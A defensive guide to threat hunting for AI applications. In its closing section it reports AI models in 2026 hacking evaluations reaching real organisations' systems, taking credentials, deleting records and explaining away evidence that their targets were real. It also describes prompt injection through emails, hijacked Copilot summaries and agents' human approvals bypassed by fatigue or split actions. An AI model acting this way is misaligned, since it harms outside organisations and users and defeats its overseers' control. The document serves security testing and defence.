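# Proactive threat hunting for AI applications: mapping the system, testing it adaptively and repairing it in rounds

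## What threat hunting means for an AI application

Threat hunting for AI applications means searching for weaknesses in products built around AI models before anyone exploits those weaknesses to do harm. The name comes from network security, where hunters look for intruders who haven't triggered an alarm. Much of the method comes from red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as the people who might attack it or be harmed by it. An AI application is the whole product, including one or more models and the prompts, data sources, tools, permissions and ordinary software around them.

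### An email, a summary and a link

A scammer can attack an assistant that summarises email by sending a message that looks like routine business but also contains text meant for the assistant, formatted so that a human reader will not notice it. When the recipient asks for a summary, the summary includes a link that the scammer chose. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes Microsoft's red-teaming experience, uses this attack as its worked example. The harm depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data.

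Researchers have since made it work on real products. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described a version that put a false security warning into the email summaries of Google's Gemini for Workspace. In January 2026 the security company Permiso reported another version, against the Copilot assistant, to Microsoft.

Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* covers three ways of asking Copilot for an email summary: a button in Outlook, a chat pane beside the message, and Copilot inside Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. When the testers appended a short, blatant instruction to an email, Copilot detected it and refused to summarise. They then made the rest of the email longer and more natural. After that, the Outlook button sometimes gave a clean summary and sometimes included scraps of the planted text. The chat pane still mostly resisted the instruction, but followed it with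 some email clients. Teams followed it most readily, returning a normal summary with the attacker's words at the end. In some cases Copilot also fetched recent internal messages and put them inside the attacker's link, so one click could have sent them to the attacker.

Permiso's account shows that the attack could work but not how often, because it gives no count of attempts. Permiso also says that data theft was not guaranteed, because it depended on the user's permissions and on other security controls. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days of the report, finished rolling out its fixes on 11 March 2026, and published the vulnerability the next day as CVE-2026-26133 (CVE is the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities). Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, reported the researchers' caution that the findings do not indicate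 widespread exploitation. He also quoted their view that people who distrust a suspicious email will believe the same words in an assistant's summary. This is plausible, but neither account describes testing it on users.

The case contains every part of an AI application. The model takes in text and produces text. The application sends it a prompt, which here consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email. The mailbox and the Teams history are data sources, the search over them is a tool, and permissions limit what that search can reach. Ordinary software displays the summary and makes the link clickable. Microsoft traced part of the problem to this software layer, specifically to how certain email clients displayed content and handled links, so a tester who examined only the model would have missed a contributing cause.

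An application becomes an agent when the model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. The example of Copilot turning to Teams messages shows how easily a summariser can move towards being an agent.

In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. The email crosses one when the application copies a stranger's text into the prompt. It crosses another when a reworded version of that text appears in a panel that the user thinks comes from Microsoft.

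### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and conventional flaws

The scammer's hidden text is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is an indirect prompt injection because it arrives in material the model reads, in this case an email, so the scammer doesn't need access to the assistant. Microsoft and Permiso call indirect prompt injection a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA.

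A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas in the email case the user is the victim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes the two in its classification of attacks. It lists jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack and uses the term "misuse enablement" for the aim of getting around restrictions on a system's output. Practitioners use the terms less consistently. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one of their operations, in which testers wrote a harmful request onto an image, as a jailbreak, but in the same box they label the technique "LLM Prompt Injection". Checking who supplied the text and who would have been harmed is therefore a better way to read a test report than relying on the label.

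Conventional flaws are ordinary software weaknesses in an AI application, such as an outdated component or an exposed password. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers who ignore input filters, databases and cloud resources will miss important vulnerabilities. Attackers can also combine weaknesses. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that the security firm Varonis had chained three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search, so that a single click on a link to a genuine microsoft.com address could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft rated the result critical on its own scale, but it scored 6.5, or medium, on the industry's common scoring system. A team that ranks repairs by score alone would have treated it quite differently depending on the scale.

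### From intruders to weaknesses

Threat hunting originally meant people searching a network for intruders that the alarms had missed. TaoSecurity's *The Origin of Threat Hunting* (2017) traces the term to the US Air Force, which in the mid-2000s popularised "hunter-killer" for missions in which security experts searched their own side's systems for advanced attackers. The blog's author brought the idea to a wider readership in 2011 with an article called "Become a Hunter".

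More definitions followed. *TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019), a report from the research organisation MITRE, lists three industry definitions alongside its own. All four describe an active search inside the defender's own network. The UK Home Office's *Detecting the Unknown* (2020) repeats an existing formula, "Incident Response without the Incident", and calls the work "human-centric". That last description is now in dispute. A widely used 2015 definition included the phrase "manual or machine-assisted". Writing for Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, its author now proposes replacing that phrase with "reasoning-driven", arguing that AI systems can do some of the reasoning.

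The most useful description of the hunter's position comes from Maxam and Davis (2024), in *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes*, who interviewed 11 hunters associated with the US Department of Homeland Security. They compare a network to a military camp: guards watch the gate, and patrols walk about inside looking for anyone who got past. The patrol assumes that someone did, although nothing shows it. Much of the research literature adds that hunters should begin from a hypothesis, meaning a specific intrusion that could have happened, and then check it against the data. (The teams in the study also worked the other way round, starting from the data.)

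For AI applications, threat hunting covers the search for exploitable weaknesses before an incident as well as the search for intruders. This wider meaning has some precedent. Tony Sager, who ran vulnerability analysis at the US National Security Agency, recalled in a comment under the TaoSecurity post that his group's work had been moving from one-off exercises towards a persistent search for "vulnerabilities and attackers". But he used "hunting" only for the search for attackers, and Maxam and Davis would object more firmly to the wider meaning. Their hunters search and take no offensive action, whereas the only way to find out whether an email assistant obeys planted text is to plant some. Many security teams would call that testing rather than hunting.

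The objection to the term is fair, but the starting position is the same. Nobody has complained, no alarm has gone off, and the hunter has only a reasoned guess about what might be wrong and a way to check it. Once an application is in use, the two searches also help each other, since a weakness found today is a reason to search the production logs for someone who found it earlier.

### How hunting differs from its neighbours

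Threat hunting overlaps with several established activities. They are easiest to tell apart by what each starts from and what its customer gets at the end.

| Activity | Starts from | Delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting for intruders | The assumption that someone is already inside, with no alarm to show it | Traces of an intruder, or a better way to detect one |
| Hunting for weaknesses | A guess about how this particular application could fail | A weakness that others can reproduce, leading to a repair and a retest |
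| Penetration testing | An agreed list of components to attack | Proof of what an attacker could do through those components |
| Red teaming | A person to imitate and a harm that person might cause or suffer | An account of how the whole system could let that harm happen |
| Benchmarking | A fixed set of inputs and a fixed way of scoring | A score that allows comparison between systems |
| Incident response | An intrusion or harm that has come to light | The intruder's removal and a limit to the damage |

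Penetration testing and red teaming differ mostly in scope. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) arranges offensive activities by depth. A vulnerability assessment comes first and looks for known problems, such as an outdated machine learning library, without exploiting them. A penetration test tries to exploit such problems within agreed limits, usually on a copy of the system. A red team then imitates a real attacker from beginning to end. In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together so that each finding immediately leads to a change in defence and a new test.

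In principle, red teaming involves more than that. The term goes back to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that its purpose was always to challenge a plan's assumptions, including the assumption that the system is worth building. They complain that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in models and neglects the systems and people around them. The Copilot case supports at least the technical part of their criticism, since the same planted text had different effects in different interfaces of one product.

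A benchmark score is easily mistaken for a security finding. A static benchmark gives every system the same inputs and scores them all in the same way, which makes it good for comparison. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that it can only measure harms its makers already had in mind. It also gives little information about the risks of a particular use. They note that the same model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. The alternative is adaptive testing, in which the tester revises each attempt based on how the system answered the last one. Permiso's testers did a small amount of this. Copilot would have passed a fixed test that contained only their first blatant message.

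### Why AI applications need different tests

Three properties of AI applications upset habits that work well enough for ordinary software.

**A language model has no reliable separation between instructions and data.** *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparison with SQL injection, an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark the input so that the database never treats it as a command. Language models have no equivalent. A model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token, whether the earlier ones came from the developer or a scammer. Developers can mark untrusted passages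 or train the model to prioritise their instructions. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither creates a boundary between instructions and data.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should limit the damage instead. He bases this on how models work and hedges it accordingly. Since it is close to a given that planted text can sway a model, a useful finding shows the application's owner what the swayed model could then do. For an application with tools, David C suggests picturing the attacker using those tools directly. In the email case, that means asking what the assistant can search and where its output can send information.

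**The same input can give different outputs.** Applications commonly pick each token with some randomness, and Harguess and Ward list the resulting variation between runs among the things that complicate testing. If an attack works one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once will miss it 95% of the time, and ten independent tries will still miss it about 60% of the time. Testers therefore repeat their attempts and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of test tasks) in which the attack achieved its stated goal. When there are many attempts to score, they often use an automated judge, a model or program that classifies each attempt as a success or failure, though it can make mistakes.

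Results can vary for reasons other than chance. Permiso's results changed with the interface, the email client and the length of the message, but its account does not separate those effects from chance.

**An AI application's behaviour can change even when its code does not.** A supplier may replace the model, a developer may reword a prompt, or a colleague may add a document to the collection that the assistant searches. Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, is an extreme case. It learned from its conversations, and NIST records that users corrupted it and Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours. Most current applications do not retrain themselves on live conversations, but Harguess and Ward still recommend repeating assessments whenever the model or its data pipeline is updated. A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt and data that was tested.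 Teams therefore rerun tests from earlier findings after every change to see whether a weakness has returned (regression tests), and they work in repeated rounds of attack, repair and retest (break-fix cycles).

Threat hunting starts with mapping the application and deciding which harms matter, and then needs a test environment where nobody outside can get hurt. Using both tools and people, the hunters choose attacks, beginning with simple ones, adapt them to what they see, count the successes and report the risk. The owners repair what the hunters found, both sides test again, and the search continues after release.

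## Mapping the application and deciding what to look for

To map an application, hunters list its components, draw how data moves between them, mark the trust boundaries, and record what each tool can read, change or send. Then they name the harms that matter and work backwards from each one to the paths that could lead to it.

As an example, an invented online shop has a support assistant that reads customers' emails, searches the shop's help pages, looks up orders, writes replies and issues refunds of up to £100. Larger refunds go to a member of staff, who reads the assistant's summary of the case and approves or refuses. The assistant also keeps a short note on each customer, which it reads when that customer writes again.

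### Listing the components

An inventory covers the models, prompts, data sources, memory, tools, plugins and hosting, along with the accounts and access keys the application uses to act. For each component, it records the version, the owner and who can change it. Some organisations must first find out which AI applications they have. In a press release from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, Keren Katz of the security company Tenable said that companies often face attacks on agents they don't realise they are running.

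Many software teams already keep a software bill of materials, a list of the code packages inside a product. Such a list would leave out much of the shop's assistant. Microsoft's June 2026 post *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* recommends adding plugins, prompt templates, tool descriptions and MCP servers to the list. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools.

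Tool descriptions, the least obvious item, are ordinary-language text that the model reads to learn what a tool does and when to use it. Anyone who can edit a description can change the agent's behaviour without touching its code, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code will miss the change. Microsoft therefore advises teams to treat tool descriptions as code, which means they should keep to a fixed version, watch for changes and check who published it.

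Attackers have already reached this layer. Microsoft counts 99 CVEs published in 2025 for MCP-related software. It also cites 336 malicious plugins found in the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026. Some posed as trading bots and stole passwords and keys. These figures show that the flaws and hostile plugins exist, but not how many people lost anything through them.

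Conventional software belongs in the inventory too. One of Microsoft's operations found a serious flaw in an outdated video-processing component. The shop's assistant has a similar component, the library that opens customers' photos of damaged goods.

### Drawing the flows and marking the boundaries

Once the list is complete, the hunters draw an arrow for every data flow between components. For each flow, they write down who can put text into it, because that person may be able to influence the model, and what the assistant can do through it.

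| Component | Who can put text into it | What the assistant can do through it |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Anyone with an email address | Read messages and attached photos |
| Help pages | Support staff, and customers who post questions at the foot of a page | Read them |
| Order lookup | Staff, and customers who fill in the delivery instructions | Read any customer's order, name and address |
| Customer notes | The assistant, after reading an email | Read and change them |
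| Refund tool | The supplier that wrote its description | Send up to £100 to the card that paid for the order |
| Approval queue | The assistant, when it summarises a case | Ask staff for a larger refund |
| Outgoing email | The assistant | Send a reply to any address |

The inbox is plainly a trust boundary. The order database is one too, even though it looks like the shop's own data, because customers type delivery instructions into one of its fields. Customer notes can also carry a stranger's words, because the assistant writes them after reading emails. When it reads a note back weeks later, nothing marks the contents as a stranger's. The model's output also crosses a boundary wherever it moves money, leaves the company or persuades an employee.

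Hunters should review the right-hand column of the table again, because applications often have more power than their job requires. OWASP calls this excessive agency. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP traces it mainly to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Hunters can check each tool for all three. The shop's order lookup has excessive permissions, because it can read every order when an email concerns only the sender's. The refund tool may have too much autonomy, because it pays out without human approval. The email tool would have excessive functionality if it could also delete messages.

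Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest assuming that a model that receives untrusted text could output anything, including any private information in its input. This is pessimistic, since the shop's model would refuse many attempts to misuse it. But applying the assumption to the finished drawing shows where the model's refusal is the only protection, and those are the places to test.

### Working backwards from harm

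A map of even a small application has too many arrows to test them all equally. Hunters narrow the search by deciding which harms matter, and the application's owner has to help decide. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that the people responsible for a system state what they want it to do and what it must never do. The shop's owner might say that the assistant must never give one customer's address to another person, pay refunds the shop does not owe, send customers a criminal's link or misinform them about their rights.

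Microsoft's red team has a scheme for describing how such a harm could come about. It has five parts:

- The **system** is the whole model or application under test.
- The **actor** is the person whom the testers imitate.
- The **tactics, techniques and procedures** describe what the actor does. A tactic is a broad stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance. A technique is a method for completing it, and a procedure is the set of steps that someone else would need to reproduce the attack.
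- The **weakness** is whatever in the system makes the attack possible.
- The **impact** is the harm that follows.

One attack can combine several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts.

Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting there and working backwards to the paths an adversary could take. They argue that this is more likely to produce findings tied to real risks than starting from attack strategies. In the shop, a hunter would start with the possibility of a stranger obtaining a customer's address. The stranger could get it from a reply, and the order lookup is what puts addresses into replies, so the hunter would find out whether the lookup checks that the sender owns the order. If it doesn't, the hunter has a weakness to test and may not need a prompt injection to test it.

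To anticipate impacts, the team considers two questions: what can the system do, and where is it used?

A model's abilities help determine which attacks could work on it. Larger models can often read base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, so an attacker may be able to hide instructions in it. A smaller model may not understand base64 at all, in which case testing for this attack would probably waste time. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that this ability may also make a model easier to jailbreak. An upgrade that improves the shop's assistant could therefore expose it to attacks that failed before, which is one reason to test again when a component changes.

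The second question is about consequences. A manipulated product description might embarrass the shop, whereas a manipulated refund costs it money.

### The actor who means no harm

The actor in Microsoft's scheme can be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, such as a person in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. The red team imitates both. Bullwinkel and colleagues judge that if a system produces the same harmful content for a determined attacker and for an innocent user, the second case is probably worse. They don't argue the point at length, but they may be right, because the attacker worked to get the content and most applications have far more ordinary users than attackers.

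A hunter who considers only attackers would leave some harmful paths off the map. In the shop, a customer might ask whether she can return an opened item. The assistant finds an out-of-date help page and tells her that she has sixty days, so she misses the real deadline. No defence against prompt injection would have helped her, because nobody attacked the system.

### What supports Microsoft's method

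Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's team carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Few teams have published a record of that size. The team tested complete applications as well as models on their own, and examined both security and safety problems.

Still, it is one company's account of testing its own AI products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in detail but don't report how many operations found something serious. They also don't compare operations that began from impacts with those that began from attack techniques. The advice to work backwards is therefore the judgement of experienced practitioners, and nobody has measured how much difference it makes. The tests also predate the widespread use of agents with many connected tools, so Microsoft's later work is a better guide for agents.

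### A checklist for agents

In April 2025, Microsoft's red team published a taxonomy of failures in agents. To compile it, Microsoft catalogued failures from tests of its own agents, had teams across the company review the results, and interviewed outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures that only agents have from older ones that matter more in agents.

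The June 2026 edition draws on a further year of tests against deployed agents and adds seven categories. Microsoft recommends that teams take each category in turn and work out whether their application could fail in that way, what would have to go wrong first, and which control, if any, would catch or stop the failure. The last column below contains a first pass at this for the shop.

| Added category | Cause | Consequence | In the shop's assistant |
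|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or tool from outside contains hostile instructions | The agent behaves differently although its code is the same | Possible through the refund tool's description |
| Goal hijacking | Hostile instructions look like part of the legitimate task | The agent works towards the attacker's goal while appearing to do its job | Possible through any email |
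| Inter-agent trust escalation | One agent claims a false identity or false permissions, and another does not check | The attacker gains privileges that the first agent never had | Not possible while there is only one agent |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | A screen or image contains instructions that people overlook and the agent reads | The agent follows them | The assistant operates no screen, but it does read customers' photos |
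| Session context contamination | An attacker introduces misleading data early in a long session | Later decisions go wrong, though no single step sets off a control | Possible in long email threads |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A hostile server exploits the trust that the protocol assumes between tools | It can override the behaviour of trusted tools | Depends on how the shop connects its tools |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tool names, prompt structure or rules for human approval | The attacker can plan with inside knowledge | Possible if a customer simply asks |

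Microsoft calls the taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", yet in the same post it tells red teams to make the seven categories mandatory. The two statements are consistent if teams must consider every category but don't have to test each one. For example, a team can't usefully test trust between agents in a system that has only one agent, but it should record that as its reason for skipping the test.

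The new categories also do not cover everything to look for. Bypassing human approval, the failure that Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently, was already in the 2025 edition. The testers wore approvers down with repeated requests, influenced whether the agent asked for approval at all, or split an action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. Prompt injection through outside content was the most reliable way in. To make a single success last, the testers often combined it with memory poisoning, in which an agent saves planted text and acts on it in later sessions.

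These findings make the shop's approval queue a concern, because staff decide on large refunds by reading the assistant's summary. A dishonest customer could sway the decision by influencing that summary. Microsoft advises generating approval requests from the underlying tool calls instead of the agent's description.

Microsoft reports these findings in phrases such as "at very high frequency", without the number of engagements, attempts or successes. A team can use them to decide where to look first, but not to estimate how likely a given attack is to work. In many of the highest-impact attacks, the testers first had to learn details of the system's design, and they often got them by asking the system directly, which a team can try in a few minutes.

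### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Hunters can also compare their map with public catalogues. The two best known, ATLAS and the OWASP lists, do different jobs.

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with countermeasures and case studies. It complements ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional attacks. ATLAS divides attacks into stages, which makes it useful for filling in the steps of a path. After attacks on OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, drew the order in which they occurred and identified chokepoints, which are techniques the attackers depended on. A chokepoint is a good place to test because blocking it could close several paths.

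The catalogue changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reported 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. EC-Council, a training company, later reported 170 techniques, which would be an increase of about half if that figure includes sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and that users can filter techniques by maturity, meaning the strength of the evidence that a technique has been in use. A "feasible" technique, for example, has worked in a research setting. A small team can use the filter to put off the more speculative techniques.

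The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is much shorter. It ranks kinds of risk and leaves the sequence of an attack aside. The 2026 edition came out in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
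7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the index through which an application searches documents)
10. improper output handling

Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied on experts' votes. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that this time the votes counted for 75% of the ranking and data from 6,639 incidents for the other 25%. The two often disagreed. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams working so hard to block injections that few successful ones reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims never noticed the attacks or companies fixed them quietly, and the data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data,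 which is a further reason to keep the customer with the wrong returns deadline on the map.

A hunter can also use the list to work backwards, starting from an impact and asking which weaknesses and entry points lead to it. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how OWASP arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points: prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring holds weaknesses that carry an attack further, such as excessive agency. The centre holds the final impacts: leaked data, runaway resource consumption and misinformation.

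OWASP limits this list to models that serve as components of an application. A separate list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025), covers models that call tools and keep memory. The shop's assistant needs both lists. The agentic list has ten risks, which overlap heavily with Microsoft's taxonomy: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, the supply chain, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and "rogue" agents that act on their own account. It includes a real case for six of the ten. More than 100 people and organisations contributed to it, but it has no incident weighting like the one in the 2026 LLM list.

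For a first pass, the OWASP lists are quicker. A team can go through twenty entries in an afternoon and notice that it forgot, say, the cost of runaway requests. ATLAS is more useful afterwards, when the team has identified a harm and needs to find the steps that lead to it. OWASP (2026) maps its entries to ATLAS and to CWE, a catalogue of types of software weakness. Using these labels makes findings easier to compare between teams. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that, in the software consultancy's experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise.

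Teams with a shared vocabulary can still treat a checklist as a box-ticking exercise, though, and a checklist can only contain what applications have in common. The shop's clearest financial risk is that the assistant gives refunds to people who aren't entitled to them. That isn't one of the three impacts at the centre of OWASP's diagram, although the entry on excessive agency would lead a careful reader to it. No public list can include the shop's £100 limit or the fact that customers can write in the delivery-instructions box. A list's ranking doesn't carry over to the shop either, because it averages over many products.

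### Ranking the paths

The hunters can now write down each path using Microsoft's scheme and rank it. The table below has no column for the system because it is always the support assistant.

| Rank | Actor | Path | Weakness | Impact | Likelihood | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stranger | Asks about someone else's order and receives the details in a reply | The lookup reads every order and does not check the sender | A customer's address reaches a stranger | Medium | High |
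| 2 | Dishonest customer | Claims repeatedly that parcels never arrived, always for less than £100 | The limit applies to each refund but not to each customer | A steady loss of money | High | Medium |
| 3 | Dishonest customer | Plants text in an email so that a false claim looks sound in the summary | Staff see only the assistant's summary | A large refund that the shop does not owe | Medium | Medium |
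| 4 | Scammer | Posts text under a help page that puts a link into the assistant's replies | The search treats customers' posts like the shop's own text | Many customers receive a criminal's link | Low | High |
| 5 | Intruder at a supplier | Changes the description of the refund tool | The shop accepts updates without checking them | The assistant misuses the tool until someone notices | Low | High |
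| 6 | Honest customer | Asks about returns and gets an out-of-date answer | Nobody removes old help pages | The customer loses the right to return an item | High | Low |
| Check now | Attacker | Sends a photo that exploits a flaw in the image library | The library may be out of date | The attacker gets into the shop's systems | Unknown | High |

The ranking multiplies likelihood by damage, with each scored one for low, two for medium and three for high. The first two paths tie at six points. The address leak goes first because the shop can absorb a bad refund but can't take back a leaked address. The next path scores four, and the three after it score three each. This three-way tie shows a weakness of the method, which can give a frequent nuisance the same score as a rare disaster. The two high-damage paths go ahead of the honest customer's here, but an owner who worries more about complaints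 than break-ins could reasonably reverse that order.

The image library has no score because its likelihood depends on its version number, which nobody has looked up. That check takes minutes, so it comes before any of the ranked tests.

The refund path shows why hunters should record exactly what a limit applies to. A customer with 50 orders just under £100 could collect almost £5,000 without exceeding the limit. Neither this path nor the address leak needs prompt injection, so a team that began with a catalogue of injection techniques might have reached them last.

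The likelihoods start as guesses, and the shop should revise them as test results come in. Staff who handle refunds should help make the first guesses, because they know how often customers already lie about missing parcels.

### People and the organisation around the application

Majumdar and colleagues would say that a map like this still leaves out too much. They argue that AI red teaming concentrates too much on models, and they propose testing at two levels. Model-level testing looks for flaws in the model, while system-level testing follows the whole project through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

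Mapping addresses much of this criticism. The questions they recommend asking at the design stage include how someone could corrupt or intercept the flow of data, and what follows from the choice of third-party components. A team can answer both from the inventory and the drawing. For agents, they also recommend mapping how the agent interacts with people, other agents and its environment. The shop's map partly does this, because it includes the approval queue and treats the summary as a way for a customer to influence an employee.

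But a box marked "staff approval" doesn't show whether the approval works. Employees expected to clear sixty cases an hour have one minute for each and will probably approve most of them. Microsoft's testers exploited this kind of fatigue. The hunter can learn about the workload by talking to the staff and their manager, and may also find actors missing from the table. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. The table has none, although a support employee could edit a help page or approve a friend's false claim.

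Other questions can't be answered from a map of today's data flows. At inception, Majumdar and colleagues would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and whose interests the project serves. At retirement, they would ask what happens to the data left behind, including the shop's notes on every customer. They also want testers to consider slow effects, such as changes in how people behave after using a system for years.

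They argue for broader red teaming but offer no trial in which it found problems that a narrower exercise missed. They acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate, that methods from conventional security may not transfer to systems with variable outputs, and that tools for mapping interactions between components still need to be developed. A small team couldn't do all of this work for every application.

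Before testing starts, the hunter can at least ask the owner the largest design question, which is whether the assistant should pay refunds or only prepare them. If it only prepared them, an employee would have to approve every payment. Staff would have more cases to read, and the approval queue would move up the ranking. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on wages, fraud losses and how long customers will wait, so the shop's management should decide, not the hunter.

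## Setting up tests that do not harm outsiders

A careless test of almost any path on the shop's list could harm someone. If a hunter checks for the address leak by asking about a stranger's order, and the leak exists, the hunter gets a real customer's address. A refund test can pay out real money. A link posted under a help page can reach customers before anyone removes it. So before the first test, the shop and the hunters decide where to test, write down what the hunters may do, and invent customers for them to attack.

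### Choosing where to test

Hunters can test the live application, a full copy of it, or a partial replica that contains only some of its components.

| | Live system | Full copy | Partial replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Complete | High, until the copy and the live system drift apart | Limited to the components it includes |
| Risk to outsiders | High, because the customers and the money are real | Low, if nothing in it can reach the real email, payment or order systems | Lowest, if its tools are dummies |
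| Cost | Little to build, but a lot of supervision and cleaning up | High, because someone must host and update a second set of everything | Low, so hunters can repeat an attack thousands of times |
| Findings it can miss | Failures too dangerous to provoke, and rare ones that need many attempts | Failures that depend on real data, real workloads or settings that differ | Flaws in any missing component, or in the connections between components |

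A partial replica of the shop's assistant might have the real model and prompt but a dummy order lookup. That would be enough to measure how often a planted email distorts the summary that staff read, but it would be useless for testing the address leak, because the suspected weakness is in the real lookup. The result would depend on whether the programmer made the dummy check the sender, so the hunters could miss a real leak or report one that the live system doesn't have.

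A full copy of the system runs the real lookup on invented customers. Its main danger is a leftover connection to the live system. If someone copies the live payment key along with the other settings, a refund issued in the copy pays out real money. The copy also doesn't reproduce the live system's human review, in which tired employees approve sixty cases an hour.

A sensible order is to run attacks that need many repetitions on the replica, then confirm the results on the copy. Testers then need the live system only for a few checks that they can't do on the copy, such as whether the live lookup has the same permissions.

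### The 2026 tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, several AI companies found that agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. The tests measured models' hacking ability, but the failures came from choices about isolation and scope that also arise when testing applications like the shop's.

Irregular, an Israeli company with about 45 employees, ran the tests for the models' developers. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, Irregular usually tells a model that it is in a safe environment and should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal.

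Anthropic began checking its past tests in July, just after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular was not involved in that breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The systems belonged to three organisations.

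Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Neither company noticed until the review. The worst-affected organisation had a web domain that matched the name of the fictional target. The models took credentials from it and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, a model's actions affected 15 outside systems, including one at a security company whose data it then reached. The third organisation had no connection with the exercise either. The two organisations that Anthropic was initially able to contact had not detected anything.

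In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It had since widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also disclosed that the model in the worst incident had deleted records.

In August, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test, as The Record reported. Irregular called this "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. OpenAI acknowledged a similar case. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Google's Heather Adkins said her team had contacted those affected and worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is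 the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Again, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model had internet access that Irregular had not intended.

The companies' accounts of the cause differ. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, whose fictional company name matched a little-known real domain. Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of its first three incidents, and a matching name in only one of them. This matters for the repair, because a better name would have protected only one of the three affected organisations, while closing the connection should have protected them all. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

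Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the incidents were largely a problem of managing a supplier. The open connection supports that reading, but Anthropic's later findings complicate it. In July, the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended. In September, it partly withdrew that explanation after finding that the models had explained away considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran that episode from earlier points. Testers should therefore not rely on an agent to notice the mistake and stop.

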